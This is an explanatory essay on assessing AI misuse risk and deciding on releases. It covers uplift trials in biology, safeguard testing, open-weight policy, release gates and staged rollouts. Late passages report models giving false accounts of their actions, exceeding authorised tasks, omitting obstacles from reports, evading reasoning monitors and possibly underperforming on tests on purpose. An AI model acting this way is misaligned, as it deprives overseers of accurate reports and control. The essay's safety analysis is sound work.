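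In RAND's interview *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the researcher Steph Guerra describes getting information from a model as "one small step" on a long pathway. Guerra adds that the risk is very hard to test from end to end, so there is room to disagree about where people get stuck. A common answer is that they lack tacit knowledge, the know-how acquired only by working in a laboratory. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest misuse of biology needs only foundational skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. The dispute matters for AI because a chatbot that can only explain things is much less dangerous if the difficulty is hands-on skill.

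### A trial of AI help for laboratory novices

Uplift is how much a product improves on what people can do with the tools they already have. An answer that looks alarming may provide almost no uplift if the same information is in a library book. Measuring uplift therefore requires a comparison group.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 76 of them could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual filters for dangerous content. Everyone took a safety course and had four hours' training in using AI models, but no teaching in biology. They worked alone on five tasks that stood in for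 stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who was in which group.

The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed had predicted higher completion rates for both groups, with medians of 27% with AI and 12% without. The virologists' predictions were the least accurate.

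The people with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. They also tended to get further before they gave up or ran out of time. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The trial's own power calculation gave it only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. The confidence interval on the main measure is consistent with AI having raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, expresses some confidence, based on the result, that there was no large effect. That confidence is reasonable for a fivefold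 effect but not for a twofold one.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much bigger effect for work done on a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study was small, with 10 participants from non-scientific backgrounds and 47 from scientific or technical ones, and all of them knew whether they were in the AI group. One of its tests was on fixing virology experiments that had gone wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22% on portions of this test, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%. The novices used older models, but Zhang and colleagues also found that models often did better alone than when a novice was using them.

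In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found that the gap between the two studies arose only partly because the laboratory novices knew what to do but couldn't do it. They went back through the notebooks and AI conversations for one of the core tasks. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group who had requested the right materials, of whom only 12 (21%) finished. But only 29 people had used both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempts, and 12 out of 29 is 41%. The practical work may therefore have been about half as big an obstacle as it seemed, though it may be harder than that for most people, since those who chose correctly were perhaps more capable to begin with. The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes.

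The trial therefore can't show how much a 2026 model would help a novice. It also can't show how much any model helps an expert, because experts ask better questions and notice wrong answers. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Some features of the trial, such as a fully equipped laboratory, made the work easier than it would be in reality, while the eight-week limit made it harder.

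Trials of this kind are also slow. A post for METR (2026) by one of the trial's authors notes that four frontier models came out during the trial, and proposes a new trial about every six months to check the quicker tests that developers use in between. The proposal covers only releases that are at least partly reversible, which excludes open-weight models.

### What developers concluded in 2026

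Anthropic's biological assessment of Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, relied on automated tests and on specialists who worked with the model and then rated its uplift from 0 to 4. A 0 meant nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search, a 2 meant that it saved an expert meaningful time, and a 4 meant insights that few people in the world could offer. None of the specialists gave it a 4, and the biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third chemist gave it a 0.

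Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model does not reach the CB-2 threshold. The document's summary says that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but the detailed discussion says that this is difficult to establish with full confidence and that Anthropic treats the model as having them as a precaution. Neither statement contradicts the laboratory trial, which tested older models. Anthropic did not test whether novices using Mythos 5.1 could finish the practical work.

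Anthropic also observed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors while others carried them forward, so for now it is a better assistant for experts than for beginners. But in another exercise, five PhD biologists, each working with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from the general biologists'. Five plans are weak evidence, but they suggest that a shortage of specialists may not hold back well-funded teams for long.

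An outside review by MCNAIR urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run more of its tests with people and commission independent risk assessments. That would help with the most important judgement, which is whether the ratings from Anthropic's experts are reassuring. Anthropic currently makes that judgement itself, and it has an interest in selling the model.

Developers can test much closer to the actual harm in cybersecurity than in biology, because an AI agent can carry out a computer attack itself, while a biological plan still needs somebody to carry it out in a laboratory. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concludes that the model has reached the company's Critical level. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra solved 42.4% of the tasks in ExploitGym,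 the test that agents left in July, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

A Critical rating describes what a model can do, but doesn't measure its uplift, which is how much it improves on what users could do without it. Astra might help a government's hacking team work faster, while giving a petty criminal abilities they never had. OpenAI would need to compare each group's results with and without the model to know which effect is larger.

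### Testing safeguards with skilled adversaries

A developer needs to know both what a product could do for a malicious user and how much of that its safeguards would allow. Anthropic's experts mostly worked with a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards, which addresses only the first question. Testing the safeguards calls for people who are skilled at breaking them and have plenty of time and an incentive to succeed.

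A test of a model's safeguards is more useful if it records how long the best tester needed to bypass them, what skill that took, and whether a beginner could reuse the result. An attack that takes an expert a month and works once is much less dangerous than one that anybody can copy from a web page. The share of harmful requests that the model refuses is a poor measure of its safeguards, because an adversary discards the attempts that fail.

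Comparing what two teams find separately gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses are left. Ecologists count fish the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose one team finds ten weaknesses and the other finds eight, with two on both lists. The second team found a fifth of the first team's weaknesses, so it probably found about a fifth of all the weaknesses. Since it found eight, there are about 40 in total. The two teams have found 16 between them, so about 24 remain. The real number is probably higher, because both teams are more likely to find the easy ones.

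Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity way to bypass Fable 5.1's safeguards. That is more reassuring the harder people have looked for one. Outsiders found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards soon after its launch. In Zhang and colleagues' study, nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

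The supplier of an open-weight model should assume that someone will remove its safeguards. RAND researchers tested several such models and found that removing the safeguards was cheap and easy, and that the models were nearly as capable as the best hosted ones. The assessment therefore has to be based on what the model can do without safeguards.

### The cost to legitimate users

Restricting a dangerous ability also restricts people who need it for something good. Such abilities are usually called dual-use. Following a 2004 report by the US National Research Council, *One Study, Two Paths* defines dual-use research as work that someone could misapply to cause substantial damage to health, agriculture, the environment, the economy or national security. For example, according to *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a model that designs antibodies against influenza could also help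 someone make a virus more dangerous.

Harmful and legitimate work can be very hard for a filter to distinguish. One of the five cases that Anthropic disclosed involved research on bird flu, and Digi24 notes that legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics. The problem is worse because malicious users are rare. Suppose a million people ask a model about a sensitive area of biology and ten of them intend harm. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly stops 1% of everybody else will block about 10,000 legitimate users. If those users were developing vaccines, blocking them could lead to deaths as well as inconvenience.

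In computer security, defenders and attackers often need the same information. Knowledge of a software flaw can help a company fix it or a criminal break in. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* acknowledges that more capable models can strengthen defences as well as enable attacks. Which side benefits more depends partly on time, because defenders have to write a fix and get everyone to install it, while an attacker needs only one system that still has the flaw.

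Developers can reduce the burden on legitimate users by restricting only the steps that help attackers most. Anthropic lets all users of Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code and relaxes some restrictions for users it has vetted, but it admits that its cybersecurity filters will still block some harmless work. Governments can also fund beneficial uses directly. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to develop medicines faster and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The lab has £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

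Open-weight models have benefits that a supplier can't easily reproduce with hosted models. Guerra points out that they support open research and let organisations run a model without depending on another company. An assessor who counts only the harm these models might do would always recommend against them.

### How much risk to accept

Somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Solving the formula for many users for p, the yearly chance of serious misuse per user, shows how low it must be to meet a given limit. If a supplier with a million users will accept a 1% chance of a serious misuse each year, p can be no more than about one in 100 million. With a billion users, it can be no more than about one in 100 billion. No test can confirm probabilities this low, so the supplier has to base its case on who might attempt misuse, what limits them and how much the product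 would help them. The limit should be stricter for more serious harms, because a society can tolerate many more frauds than epidemics.

Risk can rise by a smaller factor than uplift. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. The median forecast probability of a large outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift roughly doubled the forecast risk. That makes sense if novices with laboratory skills account for only part of the danger. However, the same forecasters had been badly wrong about the actual trial.

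Before a supplier sees any results, it should decide which ones would make it add safeguards or delay a release, because a launch date makes almost any result look acceptable. The METR post advises building the safeguards early too, since filters for dangerous biology probably took teams of engineers months to develop.

The supplier also has to choose a baseline for measuring uplift. If three companies sell equally capable models, each can truthfully say that its own adds almost nothing to what the other two already provide. All three could pass that test while together making a serious attack much easier. An assessor should therefore measure uplift against the tools that existed before any of the three models, as well as against current competitors.

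## Deciding whether to release a product that cannot be taken back

Testing and misuse assessment give the person approving a release a rough probability of serious harm. If the firm could recall the product, that person might reasonably release it and watch what happens. If the release is irrevocable, the firm also gives up the chance to act on anything it learns later. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits leaves out the value of that chance.

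### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out how to value the chance to learn more before making an irreversible decision, and Claude Henry independently reached a similar result. Arrow and Fisher considered a natural area that might be developed. If it is left alone this year, it can still be developed next year, but development would destroy the wilderness permanently. A planner who expects to learn more should therefore be more reluctant to build than the average costs and benefits suggest, even if the planner does not dislike risk. Henry showed that people who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

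A hypothetical product is worth 100 if it is safe, but it has a 10% chance of being harmful. The harm is 500 if it is permanent, or 20 if the firm can recall the product quickly. Waiting reduces the product's value by 10 if it turns out to be safe, because people go without it in the meantime.

| Choice | If safe (90%) | If harmful (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, permanent harm | 100 | −500 | 40 |
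| Release now, recall limits the loss | 100 | −20 | 88 |
| Wait, learn which it is, release only if safe | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then release | 90 | −500 | 31 |

When the release is permanent, waiting to learn is worth twice as much as releasing now. Releasing now still has a positive average value of 40, so a firm that compared it only with not releasing would approve it. If a recall would work, the firm should release at once. Waiting is worthwhile even if the delay costs 55 when the harm is permanent, but only if it costs about 2 or less when recall works.

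The probability of harm matters in a similar way. If the harm is permanent, releasing now is better than never releasing as long as the chance of harm is below about 17%, but it is better than waiting to learn more only if the chance is below about 2%. Between those two figures, waiting is the best option, even though releasing now would be better than never releasing.

Committees tend to forget the last row. Delay helps only if it produces information, and a board that postpones a launch for six months without ordering a study ends up with 31, the worst result in the table. Even an imperfect study can justify the wait. If it never raises a false alarm, it needs to catch only 18% of harmful products.

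Waiting is much less attractive when the information comes mainly from use. Doctors established RotaShield's risk to infants only after about a million and a half doses. The US telecommunications agency NTIA found a similar problem when it studied open-weight models in 2024. Most research on what such models can do uses models that are already released, so the evidence that would justify holding one back might arrive only after its release. A developer can partly avoid this problem by offering the model as a hosted service first, which provides months of information from real use while the developer can still switch the model off.

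### The ruin argument and its assumptions

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, and four co-authors argued in 2014 that averages are the wrong tool when a loss would end everything. Someone who takes a 0.1% chance of ruin once will very probably survive, but the chance of surviving 1,000 such risks is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, and the chance of surviving 10,000 is about one in 22,000. Earlier gains don't offset the ruin, because it wipes them out too. A manager who considers each release separately could accept a 0.1% risk every time without noticing how large the combined risk has become.

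Taleb and his co-authors would apply strict precaution only to harm that could spread worldwide and become total. They therefore wanted severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can spread by reproducing, but left nuclear power to ordinary risk management because they considered its accidents local.

The arithmetic is right, but it depends on several assumptions.

- The risk stays the same each time. If people learn enough from each release to halve the risk of the next, the total never exceeds 0.2%, however many releases there are.
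- The risks are independent. Perhaps there is instead a 0.1% chance that every product of a certain type is ruinous, and otherwise none is. A thousand releases then leave a 99.9% chance of survival, because all the risk was in the first.
- Refusing is safe. If a technology carries a 0.1% yearly risk of ruin but removes a natural risk of 0.2%, a society that refuses it has a 14% chance of lasting 1,000 years instead of 37%.
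- The probability is really above zero by an amount that matters. Anyone can imagine a route from almost any invention to the end of the world, so an argument that works for every non-zero probability would forbid nearly everything.

Modified crops are a poor example because of that last assumption. Taleb and his co-authors explained how such crops could spread, but didn't explain in any detail how weedkiller-tolerant maize would ruin the planet. However, the crops' good record so far doesn't refute their argument, because by the rule of three, thirty harvests without a catastrophe rule out only a yearly risk above about 10%. The argument deserves most weight where somebody can describe the route to ruin step by step and the same decision will come up many times.

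### Precaution against trial and error

The strongest claim against experimenting comes from a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on existential risks, meaning risks that would wipe out humanity or permanently cripple its future. People have learned to manage fires, cars and ordinary epidemics by suffering harm and then adapting. That method is useless for a disaster that leaves no survivors, so Bostrom concluded that people must foresee such disasters and act before the first one happens.

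Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, had attacked a more general version of that view in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that requiring a guarantee against error before any trial would prevent all trials. Without them, a society would stop finding out what is dangerous and give up the wealth and knowledge it would need to cope with surprises. Wildavsky preferred resilience, the ability to recover from harm, to anticipation, but he accepted that anticipation makes sense when people can predict a danger and know what to do about it.

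The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that a strong precautionary principle contradicts itself, because precautions can also harm people. A regulator who keeps a drug off the market until its side effects are fully known protects some patients but leaves others to die of the disease. If the principle forbids any action that might cause serious harm, it forbids both approving the drug and delaying it. Sunstein has nevertheless defended a narrower principle, close to Arrow and Fisher's position, that society should pay extra to keep its options open when it faces irreversible and catastrophic harms.

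In *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse asked why several feared technologies, including nuclear reactors and genetic engineering, had not yet caused a disaster in the United States. Part of their answer was that regulators had learned by trial and error but had taken care to make the early errors survivable. The regulators started with stricter precautions than the evidence required, paid for tests of the most feared risks and relaxed the rules as results came in.

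Genetic engineering is the best example for people who favour restricting a technology until its risks have been tested. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms. American guidelines in 1976 banned the riskiest experiments and required containment for the rest, in some cases using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Government scientists then deliberately tried to cause one of the feared accidents. In a maximum-containment laboratory, they put the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice into gut bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself, and the authorities loosened the rules over the next few years.

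This record settles much of the dispute. Wildavsky is right that people need trials, and Bostrom is right that some errors rule out a second trial, so the practical question is whether anyone can design a first trial whose worst result is bearable. Biologists were able to design such a trial by using weakened bacteria.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Nobody has made one yet, and in December 2024 a group of 38 scientists asked in *Science* that mirror bacteria not be created.

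They worried that immune systems, which recognise invaders largely by molecular shape, might fail to notice a mirror bacterium in people, animals and plants. The viruses and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check could not attack it properly either. In their technical report, the scientists argued that a mirror bacterium could grow in many places if it could live on sunlight or on nutrients that have no handedness, even though much of the food around it would have the wrong handedness. They thought that such a bacterium was probably at least a decade away. They recommended that researchers not create one, and that funders not pay for the attempt, unless compelling evidence emerged that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. One of them, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up.

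During 2025, scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss where research should stop, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells. The recommendations are not binding. Scientists also disagree about the earlier steps. A mirror version of the ribosome, which assembles proteins, could help produce drugs that the body breaks down slowly, but it would also remove a major obstacle to building a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, a Chinese chemist whose laboratory makes large mirror molecules, has argued that a distant danger is not a reason to stop that work.

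The case for waiting to build a living mirror cell is unusually strong. Waiting sacrifices little, since nobody can build one yet and chemists can already make small mirror molecules without it. Researchers can also learn more in the meantime by exposing immune cells to mirror proteins, which do not multiply. A cautious trial of the organism is much harder to defend, because maximum containment has failed before, as the SARS infection in Taiwan showed, and a single escape might be enough to cause irreversible harm. The ruin argument applies to mirror bacteria much better than to maize because the scientists have described how the bacteria could cause ruin, though parts of that explanation remain uncertain.

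The ribosome is harder to judge. It can't reproduce, so an accident with one would be manageable, and the only objection is that it makes the next step easier. A reasonable compromise would be to allow the specific drug research and agree in advance on a stage that nobody will go beyond.

### Whether to publish a model's weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights makes a similar irreversible decision, but such releases are far more common and their benefits are much larger. The developer can no longer see what users do with the model, and it may not control the distribution. NTIA notes that the French company Mistral AI published a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator.

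*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) sets out the case for restriction. Users can remove a model's safeguards on purpose, or weaken them by accident while adapting the model to their own work, and standard tests may not reveal the accidental damage. Licences are a weak barrier, since Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models even though the licence prohibited military use. Methods for building technical protections that survive retraining are still at an early stage. The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that more capable models are safe, and people may recognise a dangerous threshold only after somebody has published a model that crosses it.

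Özcan and colleagues also point out that developers disagree about what is too dangerous to release. In 2025 Anthropic flagged its hosted Opus 4 model as potentially high-risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it illustrates what Bostrom and two colleagues named the unilateralist's curse. When each developer can release a model on its own, the most optimistic one decides for everyone. If ten developers hold the same harmful model and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one of them publishes it is 65%.

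The first argument for openness is that it protects competition. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, warns of "digital feudalism", in which every business and public agency has to rent its AI from a few companies. Open weights let a hospital run a model without sending patients' records to the supplier, and let outsiders look for hidden faults before they rely on it. They also let developers experiment widely. By August 2025 developers had shared more than 38,000 altered versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's and 160,000 of those made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

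The commentary's other main argument is that openness adds little danger. It claimed that the best models gave malicious users only negligible advantages, and that others can stop an attack at a later stage, for instance by controlling the sale of dangerous materials. It concluded that restrictions should wait for confident evidence that a model poses an unacceptable risk. The point about other defences still holds, but Astra's Critical rating shows that the claim about negligible advantages no longer does, at least for computer attacks. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open models had been 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, so the added risk needs to be reassessed for each new model.

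NTIA proposed counting a risk as marginal only if open weights increase it compared with closed models, with other technology such as search engines, and with the open models already in circulation. The agency added that the existence of other unsafe models does not make it wise to publish one more.

### A high bar for banning, or tiers

More than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights in 2026, after reports that American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models. Dries Buytaert, founder of the web-publishing project Drupal, describes the episode in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). He would let developers publish by default and have governments regulate each actor for what it controls. A company that connects a model to its customers' bank accounts, for example, would answer for that choice. Under his proposal, a government could block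 a release only with clear evidence that publication would make mass-casualty or comparable harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, but he expected one to do so eventually.

The second condition is valuable. If there is an 80% chance that somebody else will soon publish an equally dangerous model, a ban prevents perhaps a fifth of the harm but still has all of its drawbacks. The demand for clear evidence is more of a problem. If it means that harm must be more likely than not, it would allow the release of a product with a 40% chance of harm. With the values used earlier, the average result of that release is 60 − 200, or −140. A strict standard protects developers from the real danger of governments banning things carelessly, but it is too strict for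 a permanent mistake of that size. It would make more sense to accept weaker evidence for a short delay with a specified study, and to require clear evidence for an indefinite ban.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, takes almost the opposite view. He would extend the US government's voluntary safety review to open-weight models, which it apparently leaves out, and ban any that fail. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model, got into an outside company's systems during a badly configured test, and Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing the weights should exempt version 1.2 from the same scrutiny. If anything, it calls for more, because Meta could switch off version 1.1 but could not take back published weights.

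Opponents reply that a ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy answers that most people get models from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on rented computers, and that American law can reach both. NTIA's observations support this for the largest models, which usually need a commercial data centre, but much less for small models that run on a desktop. Regulating platforms and rented computers would not stop a foreign state.

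Tiered access avoids some of this all-or-nothing choice. Özcan and colleagues would leave most models open. If a model exceeded a set danger threshold but had clear scientific value, they would share it only with vetted researchers, as medical databases such as UK Biobank do with patients' data. Other researchers could experiment on the model in a controlled environment without receiving the weights. Sharing the weights is riskier, even with vetted researchers, because copies can leak. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks somebody had put them on the internet. If 200 laboratories hold a copy and each has a 1% chance of losing it, the chance of at least one leak is 87%. For a model whose publication would be catastrophic, only the option that withholds the weights offers much protection.

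OpenAI in effect tiered its releases in August 2025, when it published its GPT-OSS models but kept the more capable GPT-5 closed. It had delayed the GPT-OSS release to run more safety tests, in which it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It judged that even this version stayed below its High threshold. The delay therefore gave OpenAI the information a developer most needs when deciding whether to release open weights. AI Frontiers objects to keeping open models permanently behind the frontier, and the objection is strong if developers maintain the gap only out of habit. A gap of several months is easier to defend when the developer uses the time to watch how people misuse the hosted version.

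The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. If necessary, AI Frontiers would accept compulsory outside evaluation before release and a written account of the release decision. Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and supports mandatory testing of sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. The remaining dispute is mostly about what should happen when a model does badly in the tests or the results are inconclusive.

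### Writing a release gate

A release gate is a rule, written before the results are known, for deciding whether a product may be released. It needs a threshold, the evidence that will show whether the product meets it, a named decision-maker, a burden of proof and a procedure for dissent. The wording below is an example for an open-weight model that might help people make biological weapons.

| Part | Too vague to use | Usable |
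|---|---|---|
| Threshold | No unacceptable risk | With its safeguards removed, the model does not double novices' success rate at a set of laboratory tasks, compared with the tools they had before |
| Evidence | Extensive testing | A randomised trial, plus a month in which outside specialists retrain the model to bring out dangerous abilities |
| Decider | Senior leadership | A named executive with no sales target, who needs the agreement of an outside assessor |
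| Burden of proof | Not mentioned | If the 95% range for the effect includes a doubling, the weights stay private |
| Dissent | Staff may raise concerns | Any tester may object in writing, and the decider must answer in writing before release |

The same data can lead to different release decisions, depending on who bears the burden of proof. Hong and colleagues' trial with laboratory novices estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The model passes if critics have to prove harm, because the range includes 1, which means no effect, but it fails if the developer has to rule out a doubling. An equally precise trial that found no difference would have met the developer's standard, with an upper limit of about 1.9. Putting the burden on critics may be reasonable for a product that the firm can recall, but for an irrevocable one it should usually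 fall on the developer.

A release gate also needs a rule for conflicting evidence. According to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI ran its own biological tests on GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of its model. Scores fell slightly on the tests for the company's High threshold and rose slightly overall on those for its Critical threshold, but the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. Thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and deliberately underperformed. Until someone explains such a difference, the decision-maker should go by the more worrying result.

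Thresholds also go out of date. The UK AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute tested the model without the public version's protections against cyberattacks. A release rule that relied on that test to warn of a distant danger would have needed rewriting within the year. A threshold that describes the danger lasts longer than one based on a test score. For example, one of OpenAI's two definitions of Critical cyber capability is the ability to plan and carry out new attacks on well-defended targets from only a high-level goal, though people then have to argue about what counts as well defended.

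The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* is the standard warning about burden of proof and dissent. On the evening before its launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch, because the rubber seals might not work. They could not prove that the seals would fail. NASA managers challenged the advice, the company's managers withdrew it, and the shuttle broke apart the next morning, killing all seven people on board. The official inquiry found that the officials who gave final approval did not know the engineers had objected. Requiring written objections to reach whoever gave final approval would have been a very simple safeguard.

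### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether to release a model. The framework's thresholds trigger safeguards but do not by themselves forbid a release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September at the Critical cyber level, with stronger protections against harmful use.

Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October. On 28 September OpenAI announced that it had shelved the release, more because of the model's conduct than its power. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. The model also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety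 concerns* adds that it used external tools when that was unsafe. The model had become less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult work, and the company had to choose between persistence and restraint. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done.

This was a better decision than the one OpenAI made about GPT-4o in April 2025, when it gave good test scores more weight than its testers' unease. It was also easier than deciding whether to release open weights, because GPT-6.1 would have been a hosted model that OpenAI could withdraw later. Withdrawing it would not, however, have undone anything it had already deleted or disclosed on a customer's computer. OpenAI also had less to lose by waiting because it was already selling GPT-6 Astra.

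On 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In its safety document for the new model, quoted by thezvi, OpenAI reports that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning how far a model acts as people intend. But the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

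Leaving out obstacles is a fault in how the model communicates with users, one of the two areas where GPT-6.1 had fallen short. The newer model may have done much better than GPT-6.1 and met the same threshold with a smaller version of the fault, or the threshold may have changed. Jain gave no figure for the threshold in public remarks in September, so outsiders can't tell which happened. If OpenAI had published the threshold and both models' results, anyone could have checked whether seven weeks of waiting had fixed the problem.

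## Releasing in stages and watching for harm

In a staged release, the supplier first gives a product that has passed its release gate to a small group, then widens access only if no serious harm appears. This limits the number of people an error can reach and extends testing into real use, where doctors found RotaShield's risk to infants. But a stage can be too small or too short to reveal a serious harm, and the first users take a risk on behalf of later users.

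### How large and how long a stage should be

The rule of three can also be used to decide how many users a stage needs. If a product harms a fraction p of its users, a stage needs about 3/p users to have a 95% chance of including at least one case. A harm that affects one user in 10,000 therefore requires a stage of about 30,000 users. With 3,000 users, the chance of seeing a case is only 26%, so seeing none would be weak evidence that the harm is absent.

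One case is enough only if the product is obviously to blame. If similar cases also happen by chance, the supplier will want to see several before it acts. For a 95% chance of seeing at least three cases, it needs about 6.3/p users, or 63,000 in this example.

A stage must also last longer than it takes for harm to appear and be reported to the supplier. Suppose that 1,000 people a day start using a product, that its side effect appears after 14 days, and that doctors take another week to report it. After 30 days the product has 30,000 users, but only the 9,000 who joined in the first nine days have used it for 21 days. Those 9,000 are enough to reveal a harm of about 1 in 3,000. The supplier has to wait until day 51 for the other 21,000 to reach 21 days of use. Many families had used Cutter's polio vaccine before the first paralysis appeared, so adding a few clinics each day would have given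 little warning.

As with a release gate, someone should write the conditions for stopping a stage before it starts. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of 12 AI companies. Eleven included safeguards for deployment, but only eight included conditions for halting it. Several companies have since rewritten their policies. A release should stay at its current size until somebody approves the next stage. If it expands automatically when no harm is reported, a broken reporting system could let a harmful product reach more people.

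### The cost to the first group

If a product harms each user with probability p, a stage of 3/p users will include three victims on average, however small p is. Three rashes are a small harm to accept for discovering that a skin cream causes them. If the harm is death, a stage of that size is very hard to justify unless the first users themselves have a lot to gain.

More people will suffer the harm if it is more common than the supplier expected. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, a stage of 30,000 users will include about 30 victims. The supplier can avoid most of this harm by starting with a smaller stage.

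| Stage | Users | Harm it has a 95% chance of revealing | Average cases if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1 in 100 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30 |

If the supplier stops at the end of any stage that produces a case, this plan harms an average of 3.6 people, because the release rarely reaches the third stage. But the supplier has to wait three times instead of once. If each wait takes 21 days, everyone who would benefit from a safe product gets it at least six weeks later.

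The first users should know they are first and be able to return to the old version. Many software companies start with their own staff, who can report faults quickly and have agreed to the inconvenience. But staff tend to have newer computers and more patience than customers, so customers may still have problems with a version that worked well for staff.

### CrowdStrike's update of 19 July 2024

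CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for attacks. Its sensor, the part installed on each computer, runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system. A fault there can crash the whole machine instead of a single application.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. The company released new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike did not stage the release of Rapid Response Content, which specifies the suspicious behaviour the sensor should look for. It designed this content to respond quickly to new attacks.

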